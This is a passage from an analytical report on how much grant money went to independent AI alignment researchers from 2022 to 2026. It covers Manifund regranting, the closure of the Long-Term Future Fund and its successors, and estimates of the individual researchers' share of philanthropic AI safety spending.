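The fund's lifetime total provides a rough check on the estimate of $3 million for 2025. EA Funds puts that total at just under $35 million for more than 820 grants. The published figures from 2018 to March 2024 account for about $26 million and 640 grants, which leaves about $9 million and 180 grants from spring 2024 until the fund closed in 2026. If the fund kept spending $488,000 a month until the end of 2024, it would have spent about $4 million of that, and spending $3 million in 2025 would leave $2 million for 2026. The estimate is therefore plausible, but these figures can't confirm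 it. If the lifetime total excludes grants that recipients kept private, the remainder grows to about $11 million and 245 grants, and $3 million for 2025 looks low.

Any estimate of how much of that money reached independent alignment researchers is a guess. If they still received a third of the $3 million in 2025, at the same average amounts as before, it would have paid for about 25 one-person grants, half as many as in 2023, and about 11 researcher-years.

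## 2023 to 2026: grants made in public on Manifund

Manifund began regranting in mid-2023, while the LTFF was raising its bar and keeping applicants waiting. Manifund's review of 2023 gives speed as one of the main reasons for the program, because the collapse of FTX had made funders especially slow to decide. Manifund, which had about $2 million, took the idea of regranting from the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, which had distributed about $100 million in six months.

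### How a grant works

A researcher posts a public proposal that describes the project and sets a minimum amount, a funding goal and a deadline. Regrantors and other donors offer money. If the offers reach the minimum before the deadline, Manifund pays the researcher, who also signs a grant agreement. Donors can keep adding money, but only up to the goal, as a commenter named Jordan noted in a discussion of another Manifund program.

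A regrantor can also approach someone they want to fund. In either case, the regrantor writes a public explanation, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to usually defer to its regrantors. It generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

In an invented example, a researcher asks for $40,000 to work for six months and sets a minimum of $10,000. A regrantor offers $8,000 and two donors offer $1,500 each. The total of $11,000 is above the minimum, so Manifund pays it. If nobody else gives, she has enough for about seven weeks at the rate she planned. Dividing $11,000 by the six months in her proposal would give $1,833 a month, which is not the rate she or her funders intended. A monthly rate calculated from a Manifund page therefore makes sense only if the project reached its goal or the researcher shortened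 the work to match the money.

Manifund is a charity and can pay individuals directly, whereas SFF's applicants have to find a fiscal sponsor first. This also helps donors who give from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that usually pays only registered charities. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* lists independent researchers, career changes and travel among the grants that are hard to make from such an account.

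### Who the regrantors are and how much they had

In 2023, an anonymous donor chose five regrantors and gave them a pool of $1.4 million, with a maximum of about $400,000 each. Manifund chose eleven more because it wanted to try people with little or no record as grantmakers. It gave them about $50,000 each, mainly from an SFF grant. Four of the eleven had applied for the role.

The donor's five regrantors had excellent credentials but little time. Apart from Evan Hubinger, who made nine grants, they made grants less often than other regrantors, and much of their money was still unspent in December. They then recommended so many grants in the last weeks that Manifund had to turn down two it would normally have approved. For a researcher seeking a stipend, the month of the request could apparently matter as much as its quality.

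| Year | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | about $50,000, or up to about $400,000 | about $1.8 million |
| 2024 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 to $350,000 | $2.1 million |
| 2026 (plans) | 10 to 35 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $2 million to $5 million |

For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and initially announced ten regrantors, most of them researchers or managers at AI safety organisations and AI companies. It looked for people with good judgment of projects, about five hours a month to spare and contacts that other funders lacked, and mostly avoided professional grantmakers. The regrantors' individual budgets, taken from Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program*, an automated check of Manifund's site, add up to about $1.75 million. Top-ups for active regrantors may explain the rest.

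Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of every regrant, lists 146 payments between April 2025 and June 2026. Three of the ten regrantors announced at the start had budgets but made none of these payments. Two others, Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, together gave about 40% of the money.

Manifund describes its plans for 2026 differently in two documents. *Regranting in 2026* says that with $2 million, it would start 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. But *Who we'd like as regrantors* names 34 people to whom Manifund would like to give $50,000 each if it raises $2 million. Some of them had not yet agreed. Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own, including employees of AI companies, to join as regrantors.

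People argued in the comments on Manifund's launch post about how it had picked its first regrantors. One commenter objected that Chen's wife, who had built much of the site, received $50,000 to give away although she had no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that the two of them needed budgets to test the site by using it. Another commenter thought $5,000 or $10,000 might be enough for that. Chen disagreed because $10,000 pays for only one or two months of someone's salary after tax and so amounts to a single grant, though this doesn't explain why the test needed $50,000.

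### Yearly totals

The figures for April 2025 onwards in the next table are sums of the dashboard's rounded amounts. The 2024 figure is the dashboard's $5.1 million lifetime total minus those payments and the roughly $1.9 million that regrantors gave in 2023.

| Period | From Manifund's records | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.06 million for 88 projects | none |
| 2024 | about $1.2 million in regrants, January 2024 to March 2025 | $1.5 million for AI safety |
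| 2025 | $1.14 million in 99 regrants, April to December | $6 million in 234 grants |
| January to June 2026 | $0.84 million in 47 regrants | about $3 million |

The 2023 total covers all causes. About three-quarters of it, $1.57 million, went to 27 technical AI safety projects. The 88 projects include 34 impact certificates, most of them for small forecasting projects. An impact certificate is a share in a project that pays out if the project later wins a prize.

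The outside estimate of $1.5 million in AI safety grants on Manifund in 2024 is plausible. Regrantors gave about $1.2 million over 15 months, so other donors on the site would have had to give at least $300,000 to reach that total.

The $6 million estimate for 2025 is much harder to reconcile with the dashboard. Manifund says its regrantors gave away $2 million "in 2025", but that figure covers a grantmaking cycle that ran until June 2026, and it is only a third of the estimate. The rest presumably came from donors who used Manifund to handle their payments. One is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the same outside survey lists separately with $10 million for 2025, so some money may be counted twice. AISTOF has also used Manifund for a $400,000 loan to one organisation and investments of $400,000 and $350,000 in two others. If the $6 million includes such loans and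 investments, it isn't a total of grants. The estimate of $3 million for the first half of 2026 has the same problem.

Manifund's totals also include causes other than AI safety. Its *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* describes more than $5 million raised for hundreds of projects "across causes". The regrants are much closer to an AI safety total. Those from April 2025 onwards include grants for organ donation, a drug trial to reduce the need for sleep and videos about free speech in Britain, but the ones clearly unrelated to AI safety total less than $100,000.

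The 2023 review counts projects, while the dashboard counts each regrantor's payment separately. The dashboard's 146 payments went to 88 projects. The median payment was between $6,000 and $7,000 and the average was about $13,600. Both are far below the LTFF's average grant of $38,000, but many payments were only part of what a project received.

### A sample of one-person alignment grants

The 2023 sample includes grants for which Manifund's review identifies one person and describes technical work that takes that person's time. From April 2025, it includes dashboard projects if the title names technical AI safety work or one person's experiments with models. It excludes projects if the title names an organisation, a training program, a trip, an event or a career change, or if a regrantor describes the project as a team's. Software work counts if it is for safety research. Multiple payments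 to the same project count as one grant.

| Period | Projects | Amount | Median | Largest | With a stated term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (examples only) | 2 | $60,500 | not meaningful | $50,000 | 1 |
| 2024 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| April to December 2025 | 13 | $168,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 1 |
| January to June 2026 | 7 | $75,000 | $7,000 | $41,000 | 0 |

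The two examples from 2023 are Bloom's interpretability research and $10,500 for introductory resources on singular learning theory. There were surely others. Four large recipients limit how much they can have received, however:

- $400,000 for computing and other costs of research projects that Ethan Perez mentored
- $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour
- $190,000 for MATS
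- $143,000 for Timaeus, an interpretability organisation

If all four belong to the $1.57 million for technical AI safety, about $500,000 remains for the other 23 projects, an average of about $22,000 each. Some of those were organisations too, so independent researchers probably received well under a third of the technical money that year.

The few 2024 grants that Manifund describes in detail don't fit the rule. The largest, for $190,000, paid consultants to write questions that test a model for dangerous knowledge. Another, for $8,000, funded the start of Gavin Leech's overview of the field.

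The 20 projects from April 2025 onwards received $243,000, about 12% of the regrants in that cycle. Apart from unclear titles, this is an upper limit for regrants to independent researchers under the narrow rule, because a title such as "Split Personality Training" doesn't show how many people worked on the project or whether the money only paid for computing time. Half of the 20 received $7,000 or less, which is about one month's pay at the LTFF's median rate in 2023 and 2024. A grant of that size can pay for finishing a paper or cover a gap between two stipends, but few people could rely on one to fund a year of work.

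Only one of the 20 has a stated term. Marius Hobbhahn paid $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September for "3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect", a tool for testing AI models. If the two payments covered the same three months, the rate was $6,667 a month, almost the same as the LTFF's median. A grant for a career change into AI safety research and software engineering, included only in the broad count, provided $32,000 for three months, about $10,700 a month.

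The dashboard doesn't list the amounts that projects requested, which are on the individual project pages, so the sample can't show how often an alignment researcher received only part of a request. In 2023 people submitted 150 proposals through the open call, and Manifund made 54 grants by all routes. At least 96 of the proposals, or 64%, therefore had no grant by the end of the year, though some may still have been raising money.

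Of the 88 projects funded in the latest cycle, 25 received money from more than one regrantor. Manifund's public list of one regrantor's payments includes sums such as $5,167 and $14,901, which look like the amounts that projects still needed to reach their funding goals. A project that received several small payments may therefore have met its goal exactly.

### Three researchers and their donors

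On Manifund, several people could fund one researcher, as they did with Joseph Bloom. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor with a small budget, gave him $25,000 in July 2023. Dylan Mavrides, a private donor, gave another $25,000, the largest independent donation on the site that year. To justify his grant, Abramovitch could cite both a recommendation from Nanda and software that other interpretability researchers already used.

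*Regranting in 2026* describes Abramovitch's money as enough for six months of research, which would be $4,167 a month. Mavrides's share brings the total to $50,000, or $8,333 a month over the same six months, the same rate Bloom had received from the LTFF. But Mavrides's donation might have paid for more months instead, in which case Bloom's monthly rate was lower.

His published grants from the three funders, including LTFF and Lightspeed, total $152,000, enough to cover about 18 months at $8,333 a month. He had been working independently for about six months when Abramovitch funded him, so the grants may well have been consecutive.

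He later released a library for training sparse autoencoders, worked with Google DeepMind on a collection of them and became model transparency lead at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund lists his grant among its successes in a post asking for donations, so his case isn't evidence of what a typical grant achieved. The other two funders also paid for some of his time.

In October 2023 Becker, the only donor, gave Rob Long $7,200 (about $6,200 a month) for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, so that Long could work on it instead of applying for jobs. The term was shorter than almost any in the LTFF's records. Long studied whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, so his grant isn't included in either alignment count. A year later he founded Eleos AI, a research organisation that has since raised more than $2 million.

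A researcher known as thebes received three payments in November 2025 for the "model tinkering" described in the proposal. Becker paid $10,000 and $8,000, and Chen paid $3,000. An LTFF table would probably list this as one grant of $21,000. The dashboard makes it look like three grants, but also shows that at least two people independently decided to pay. There is no stated term or breakdown between pay and computing, so the $21,000 could have covered three months' living costs or gone mostly to running experiments.

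Shared funding can also cause delays. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports some "funding chicken", in which regrantors who like a project wait for somebody else to pay for it. For Apollo Research, Manifund solved this by arranging for three regrantors to contribute to a $310,000 grant. An individual who needs $20,000 is less likely to get that much attention, though a single regrantor can cover the whole amount.

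### What the public pages add

Manifund publishes proposals before anyone has agreed to fund them, whereas the LTFF's payout reports list successful applications. In principle, a reader can see who asked for a stipend on Manifund and got nothing, how much they wanted and any budget they included. Regrantors also discuss proposals in the comments, where applicants can reply. Brian Wang, who applied for money to develop antiviral drugs, called this exchange "a breath of fresh air".

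Regrantors' public comments can help a researcher raise money elsewhere. Manifund believes they helped Timaeus when it applied to SFF. According to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, its regrantors were Timaeus's first funders but not its largest, and their money let the work start months earlier. An individual could similarly use a small grant to produce a first result to show a larger fund.

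The reasons also show how much the grants depend on personal connections. Hubinger had mentored the main recipient of the Timaeus grant, and Adam Gleave had mentored the author of the resources on singular learning theory. Both knew far more about their grantees than a stranger could have learned from a few hours with an application form. An applicant who has no mentor with a budget must rely on the open call, and Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves.

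Progress reports are less consistent. Bloom sent Abramovitch an update every month, and Long called his grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report. Manifund said in its 2023 review that grantees and grantmakers usually had little contact after the payment, and that it offered no further support. The dashboard doesn't record whether people finished the work or stayed in the field.

Some people don't apply to Manifund because it publishes everything. In 2023 it paid $13,000 towards a doctoral student's medical expenses and salary, and a commenter on the launch post thought such information should eventually be private. Another pointed out that people with unusual names have more to lose, because anyone who searches for them will find the application. Chen wanted almost no information to be private but put the chance of Manifund changing its policy within a year at 30%. Rather than make private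 grants, Manifund sent people with sensitive projects to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy, so its public record has no gaps like those left by the LTFF's 52 private grants.

The public totals are incomplete even for the people they include. The dashboard lists payments from regrantors, so Mavrides's half of Bloom's money wouldn't appear in it. For the largest projects, it also shows the total raised on the site, which can be much higher. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, received $135,000 from regrantors and $238,000 overall. Neither figure includes a salary, savings or a grant from another fund. A researcher who raised $7,000 on Manifund might have worked for one month, or might already have had a year's stipend and needed the money for computing.

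## 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund closes and other funds take over small grants

On 11 August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, the same day, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds puts the LTFF's lifetime total at just under $35 million, which averages a little under $43,000 per grant.

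The fund still had about $3.7 million, enough for seven or eight months at the rate it was spending in 2023 and early 2024.

### Why the managers stopped

Parikh gives his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* and notes that the other managers may disagree with some of them. When the fund started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety. Since then, several grantmakers have started large programs for technical research, career changes and policy work, and funders are now working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

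He also doubts that the field most needs more hours of evaluation. He would rather improve its ability to notice important ideas that other people underrate, and he thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do that because they spend little time on research or building organisations. This was partly why the LTFF relied on part-time managers. But Parikh accepts that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, which a part-time committee can't easily provide. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

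The reason that bears most directly on independent researchers is legal. Parikh writes that most LTFF grants fitted comfortably within what the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, can do, but that many of the grants that excited him most were legally complex. His first example is grants to individuals. The complex grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit CEA's operations. He doesn't describe a case, but the Wentworth grant that the managers passed to a private funder in December 2021 is probably a good example.

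Parikh considers this a reasonable trade for CEA and says his unwillingness to make it is a personal preference, which doesn't apply to the new fund. That seems only partly right, because the Transformative AI Fund is also part of CEA and plans to pay individuals, so it will have to do the same legal work. Parikh adds that EA Funds and CEA are trying to make such grants easier.

### The last $3.7 million

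The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million on existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects and to give about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. They expected to distribute most of the $2.8 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons and the rest through the LTFF's usual process. Habryka expected the LTFF to contribute about $2 million to that round, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the usual process.

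Applicants who had allowed the LTFF to share their proposals didn't need to apply again, because the managers had already sent those proposals to Lightcone Commons. Everyone else had 12 days from the announcement to apply to the round.

Parikh argued that this plan respected the donors' wishes because he, Habryka and perhaps other managers would still help decide where the money went by taking part in the round. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's contribution, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. On $2 million, the waiver was worth about $100,000.

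A commenter welcomed the waiver but said fees were the less important part of the problem. In such a small field, the commenter argued, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the people who allocate the money. The commenter thought this inevitable and acceptable "as long as its recognised".

This objection seems right, and the roles in the first round overlap a great deal. Habryka was an LTFF manager, runs the platform and is one of its evaluators. Parikh led the LTFF, is an evaluator, and directs the ARM Fund, which also planned to contribute about $2 million. Roles overlapped in a similar way at the LTFF from the start, and people who know a researcher's work well are often the best judges of it. But a donor who wants to check for favouritism needs to know who recommended each grant and why. By default, evaluators on Lightcone Commons show their reasoning to funders and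 other evaluators, but not to the public.

### What an individual can apply for

Three organisations now offer individuals roughly what the LTFF did: the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact. BlueDot began by running courses on AI safety and has since become a large source of small grants.

| Program | Size of a grant | Term | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | usually $10,000 to $150,000 | none stated | no promise yet |
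| Lightcone Commons | no stated range | none stated | two to five months, or less for a direct grant |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | none stated | about 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | agreed case by case | about 2 weeks |

None of these funds publishes a rule for setting stipends like the LTFF's, which was 70% of industry pay. The LTFF's median rate for one-person alignment grants in 2023 and 2024 was $6,700 a month. At that rate, $10,000 would last six weeks, $20,000 three months and $150,000 nearly two years.

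### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking program at the Astralis Foundation, heads the new fund full-time, and the fund is hiring a second grantmaker. Parikh, who advises the fund, says it has a new name because the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, and a new team should build its own reputation.

Individuals can apply to EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund at any time and don't need an introduction. Its scope includes technical research and training for researchers, so independent alignment researchers are eligible. The fund says that its grants rarely exceed $300,000.

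But the fund's main concern is new organisations. EA Funds expects people who have grown rich from AI to give a great deal of money, and cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. It argues that only organisations can absorb money on that scale, because they can hire people and run projects. The field already has many fellowships, courses and upskilling grants for developing people, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that would employ them. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens.

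The argument works well for founders but applies much less to someone like Wentworth, who has worked on his own agenda for years and whose stipend is very small. The fund might still pay such a person, but its stated reasons for existing would not make them a high priority. People at the start of their careers could also find that the fund thinks other programs already cover upskilling.

Its budget is small so far. The seed grant, which the launch post rounds up to $1 million, would have covered about two months of the LTFF's spending at its 2023 and early 2024 rate. Lundin hopes to raise several times more.

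EA Funds recognises how much slow decisions hurt individuals. It says applicants who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job, and that "people need to eat and keep the lights on". But it declined to promise a response time until it could meet one, and warned that decisions would be slower in the first few months.

The fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause and size and explain some representative ones. The totals will include private grants, which the public database will omit, so readers should be able to see how much money the database leaves out. EA Funds promised the first report by the end of 2026 and doesn't seem to have published it yet. We can't count the alignment researchers the fund supports without a list of grants, and we can't estimate their number from its $1 million of seed money.

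### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is a platform on which several funders make grants together, using a version of the S-Process. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with another round about every three months.

| Funder in the first round | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
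| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| LTFF | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $200,000 and about $100,000 |

These amounts add up to about $24.3 million. The list was tentative, and any funder could leave before the end. The funders other than Tallinn had pledged about $14.3 million, well over what his condition required.

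Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders rank both projects and evaluators. When two funders want to support the same person, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a researcher up to $40,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $60,000. They split the first $40,000 three to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $20,000 alone. The researcher gets $60,000, half from each. If both funders list their share, the public record will show two $30,000 grants for one stipend.

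No funder or evaluator can veto a grant, so one enthusiastic funder can be enough to support a researcher with unusual ideas. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, which helps researchers who are already known.

Applying is easier than at SFF. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and logistics, and applicants can edit them after submission. Individuals don't have to find a fiscal sponsor first, because Lightcone provides the sponsorship itself if it decides the work is charitable. If the work isn't charitable, the application can still go to funders who are free to pay for it. Using a nonprofit for some grants and a company for others deals with the problem that bothered Parikh at CEA. Applicants can live almost anywhere, though Habryka thinks it is nearly impossible to send money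 to Russia or India.

The timetable is harder on people who live from one grant to the next. Someone who applied on 23 August 2026, the deadline for the first round, could expect an answer around 23 October and the money within another month. Someone who applied a day later would wait until about 23 January 2027 for an answer, and perhaps until late February for the money. The LTFF's median response time in its busiest period was 29 days. To avoid a gap in pay, a researcher with a six-month stipend might have to apply for the next one almost as soon as the first began.

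Direct grants, which work much like SFF's speculation grants, could fix this. Habryka planned only a limited number in the first round, but wants most successful applicants to eventually get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

It is less clear how carefully anyone will read a stranger's application. A screening team reads every application as it arrives, but evaluators can ignore those outside their expertise. Habryka estimates that an evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round, and he describes a pool of thousands of applications. An evaluator who spent 50 hours on 2,000 applications would have a minute and a half for each. Evaluators will have to rely on tags, AI tools and what they already know about the field, and relying on what they know favours applicants they have heard of, as it did at the LTFF.

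Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders direct through them, which is $1,200 on a $60,000 stipend and $20,000 on a $1 million grant. An evaluator short of time therefore has some reason to focus on large requests. The incentive may be weak, since funders choose how much to entrust to each evaluator and may value someone who finds good small grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, calls the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea, though he had a stake in it as an evaluator in the first round.

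By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its website that the first round's grants were decided and had linked to a report on them. The counts here do not include those grants. The planned total of $15 million to $25 million cannot be used in their place, because it covers charities, companies and political advocacy as well as individuals.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot's first Rapid Grants were for current participants and facilitators on its courses. They paid for things like hosting an application or recruiting participants for an experiment, but typically not for the time people spent on their projects, so they would not have counted as stipends. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that BlueDot widened the program beyond computing costs to include events and small bets on talented people.

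The program has since grown quickly. BlueDot had made about $400,000 in grants when it announced plans to give ten times as much, and by late November 2026 its Rapid Grants alone had passed that target. The totals below come from BlueDot's grants page, and the averages are calculated from them.

| BlueDot program | Awarded | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | $4.3 million | 1,359 | about $3,200 |
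| Career Transition Grants | $5.3 million | 84 | about $63,000 |
| Seed Grants, for new projects and organisations | $1.5 million | 19 | about $79,000 |
| Media Grants | $803,000 | 11 | about $73,000 |

BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* now lists time and living costs among the things it will fund. An application takes about 15 minutes, and successful applicants get a lump sum. People outside BlueDot's courses can apply, but active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community have a better chance. The average grant would cover about two weeks at the LTFF's median rate, so most grants probably pay for expenses or short pieces of work.

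The Career Transition Grants are the closest replacement for an LTFF stipend. They pay for a defined period of full-time work, which can be research and can lead to "a sustained independent contribution" instead of a job. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants must show recent evidence that they are already moving into the field, though work in another field can count as evidence of ability. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate.

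BlueDot supervises these grantees much more closely than the LTFF supervised its own. They send weekly updates, discuss their progress in regular meetings and write a report at the end. They still count as independent under the counting rule because, under BlueDot's agreement, they are not employees and the money is a fellowship grant. They work out their own taxes. Grantees who take a full-time job partway through return the remaining money, so BlueDot may end up paying less than the $5.3 million it awarded.

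BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including China, India and Russia. Habryka also expects to be unable to pay people in India, so an independent researcher there has little chance of getting a grant from either organisation.

BlueDot's 84 Career Transition Grants are worth more than the $4.5 million in the LTFF's broad count for its busiest 16 months, which supports Parikh's point that other funders had moved into the area. But the comparison is rough because BlueDot's total includes biosecurity and policy careers. The total has no separate figure for technical alignment research and no grant durations, so it can't be used to calculate the number of independent researchers or a monthly rate.

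## What share of AI safety spending went to individual researchers

Independent alignment researchers received between 1% and 8% of philanthropic AI safety money in each year from 2022 to 2024, and less than 1% in 2025. The share fell in 2025 mostly because spending on organisations rose sharply.

### Which total to use

The total covers private funders' grants to outside people and organisations. It excludes government programmes, universities' own budgets and the safety teams inside AI companies. Grants are the right comparison for showing how donors divided their money. They also have the best public records, since AI companies don't usually publish what they spend on safety.

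Including company safety teams and academic work would raise the 2023 total from $82 million to $125 million and cut the individual researchers' share from 3.5–7.4% to 2.3–4.9%. Stephen McAleese, who has made several estimates of the field's size, modelled the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, in 2023. He multiplied a guess at each team's size by typical pay, then doubled the result to cover insurance, offices and other costs. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He put academic work at about $11 million for 2023, nearly all of it from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency.

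Including government money would reduce individual researchers' share further. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than all the private grants of that year, though it didn't say how many years the money would cover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since raised £27 million for alignment research from governments, companies and philanthropic funds. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and it announced 60 grantees. Private funders contributed some of the £27 million, so adding it to the private grants would count that part twice.

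The share also depends on the year in which a grant is counted. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) tried to count money when organisations spent it, and spread grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, over several years. It estimated the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.6 million in 2016. The LTFF's one-person alignment grants in 2022 totalled more than the 2014 estimate for the whole field.

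The newer totals count the full amount of a grant in the year the funder makes it. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021, for example, covered five years. A few grants of that size can make individuals' share look small in one year and large in the next, even if the number of people working hardly changes.

### The published totals

For 2024, McAleese went through the funders' grant lists and added up the grants he considered AI safety. He estimated where a fund's list was incomplete. For 2025, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) combines grant lists, funders' public statements and private communications, and calls many of its figures best guesses. It doesn't give a total, so the 2025 total in this table is the sum of its figures.

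| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $63.6 million | $409 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | not included | $60 million |
| SFF | $13.2 million | $35 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | not included | $30 million |
| AISTOF | not included | about $15 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, which mainly funds academics | not included | $10 million |
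| NSF | $10 million | not included |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | not included |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million | not included |
| LTFF | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | $3 million | not included |
| Manifund | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Other | $1 million | not included |
| Total | $111.2 million | $566.2 million |

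Without the NSF, which is a government funder, the 2024 total is $101.2 million.

McAleese's figure for SFF in 2024 may be too low. He found $19.86 million in grants for all causes and counted two-thirds of it as AI safety funding. Manifund reports that SFF's own chart shows $41 million for that year. If two-thirds of that was for AI safety, total AI safety spending rises by about $14 million and the share for individuals falls by about an eighth.

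No complete total of AI safety spending exists for 2023, but adding McAleese's estimates for the main funds comes close. He estimates that Open Philanthropy spent $46 million, SFF (including Lightspeed) about $30 million and the LTFF $4.3 million. Manifund's $1.6 million for technical AI safety brings the total to about $82 million. This omits smaller funders and individual donors, so the real share for independent researchers was probably a little lower than the estimate below.

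The total for 2022 is the least certain. A reader checking McAleese's calculations posted unlabeled yearly amounts, including $119 million for 2022. These might cover only Open Philanthropy. In that case, adding $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $18 million from SFF and $6 million from the LTFF would bring the total to about $175 million.

Two other figures fit $119 million better than $175 million. In mid-2023 McAleese projected that the main funders would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022. They gave $80 million in 2023, so if the projection was right, they gave about $115 million in 2022. A commenter on *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* (2025) calculated that funding for longtermist causes and existential risk fell by 13% from 2022 to 2024. A fall to $101 million would be 15% from $119 million and 42% from $175 million. Neither check is strong, since the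 first uses a projection and the second covers more than AI.

### Ceilings for 2024 and 2025

The LTFF and Manifund made most of the small grants, so their combined AI safety spending is a rough upper limit on what individual researchers received. In 2024 it was $5.5 million, or 4.9% of McAleese's $111.2 million total and 5.4% of the total without the NSF. In 2025 it was $7.2 million, or 1.3% of $566 million. An earlier edition of Manifund's survey had $9 million out of about $554 million, or 1.6%. These amounts include many grants to organisations, so independent researchers must have received less from the two funds. The limit excludes SFF's few grants to named researchers.

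The share fell from about 5% in 2024 to about 1% in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the totals cover different funders. Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences account for $115 million of the 2025 total and are missing from the 2024 total. McAleese left Longview out because it was smaller and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Longview has since said that it more than doubled its giving between the two years.

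Coefficient's figure is also broader, because Manifund adds up two whole funds, while McAleese selected individual AI safety grants. These are Coefficient's fund for AI ($324.3 million) and a fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million). Some of the money in the second fund probably had little to do with AI. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. Using that number would reduce the total to about $508 million.

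Some of the money is also counted twice, because Manifund's $6 million includes 17 AISTOF grants worth $1.75 million. Removing them lowers the total by only 0.3% but lowers Manifund's figure by almost a third, to $4.25 million. AISTOF's $15 million is uncertain. It comes from Trace, a grants database, and Manifund calls Trace's totals for funders that don't report their donations "our best guesses".

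The comparison is closer if we count only the four funders that appear in both columns and, for Coefficient, only its AI fund. Their total rose from $82 million to $367 million, and the ceiling fell from 6.7% to 2.0%. Most of the fall in the ceiling therefore seems real, although these figures still aren't fully comparable because SFF's 2025 amount covers all causes.

### How much the LTFF gave in 2025

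The $3 million estimate for the LTFF in 2025 comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the earlier edition of Manifund's survey. The newer edition uses EA Funds' public database, which lists only $1.2 million in 20 grants for that year.

If a third of the $1.2 million went to one-person alignment grants of the usual size, it would have paid for about ten, compared with 25 from the same share of $3 million. For people who relied on the LTFF, this was close to the fund closing a year before it formally did.

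But the database is probably incomplete. It shows $1.2 million for 2025 and $0.69 million for 2026. If that were all, the fund would have spent about $7 million of the remaining $9 million in its lifetime total in the last nine months of 2024, well above its earlier rate. Late entries explain some of the difference, since Manifund saw seven back-dated grants appear within two weeks, and private grants may explain more. The low estimate for 2025 uses $1.2 million and the high estimate keeps $3 million.

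### The share in each year

The low estimates use the narrow count (one person, technical research, no employer). The high estimates also include doubtful cases and the types of grant in the broad count.

- **LTFF:** The low values for 2022 and 2023 are the tallies of one-person grants. For 2024 and 2025 there is no full tally, so the low value is 22% of the fund's spending and the high value starts from 33%, the shares in the two periods with detailed reports. All the high values are then multiplied by 1.6, because the broad count was 1.6 times the narrow one in the busiest period. The fund's total for 2024 was $5.4 million.
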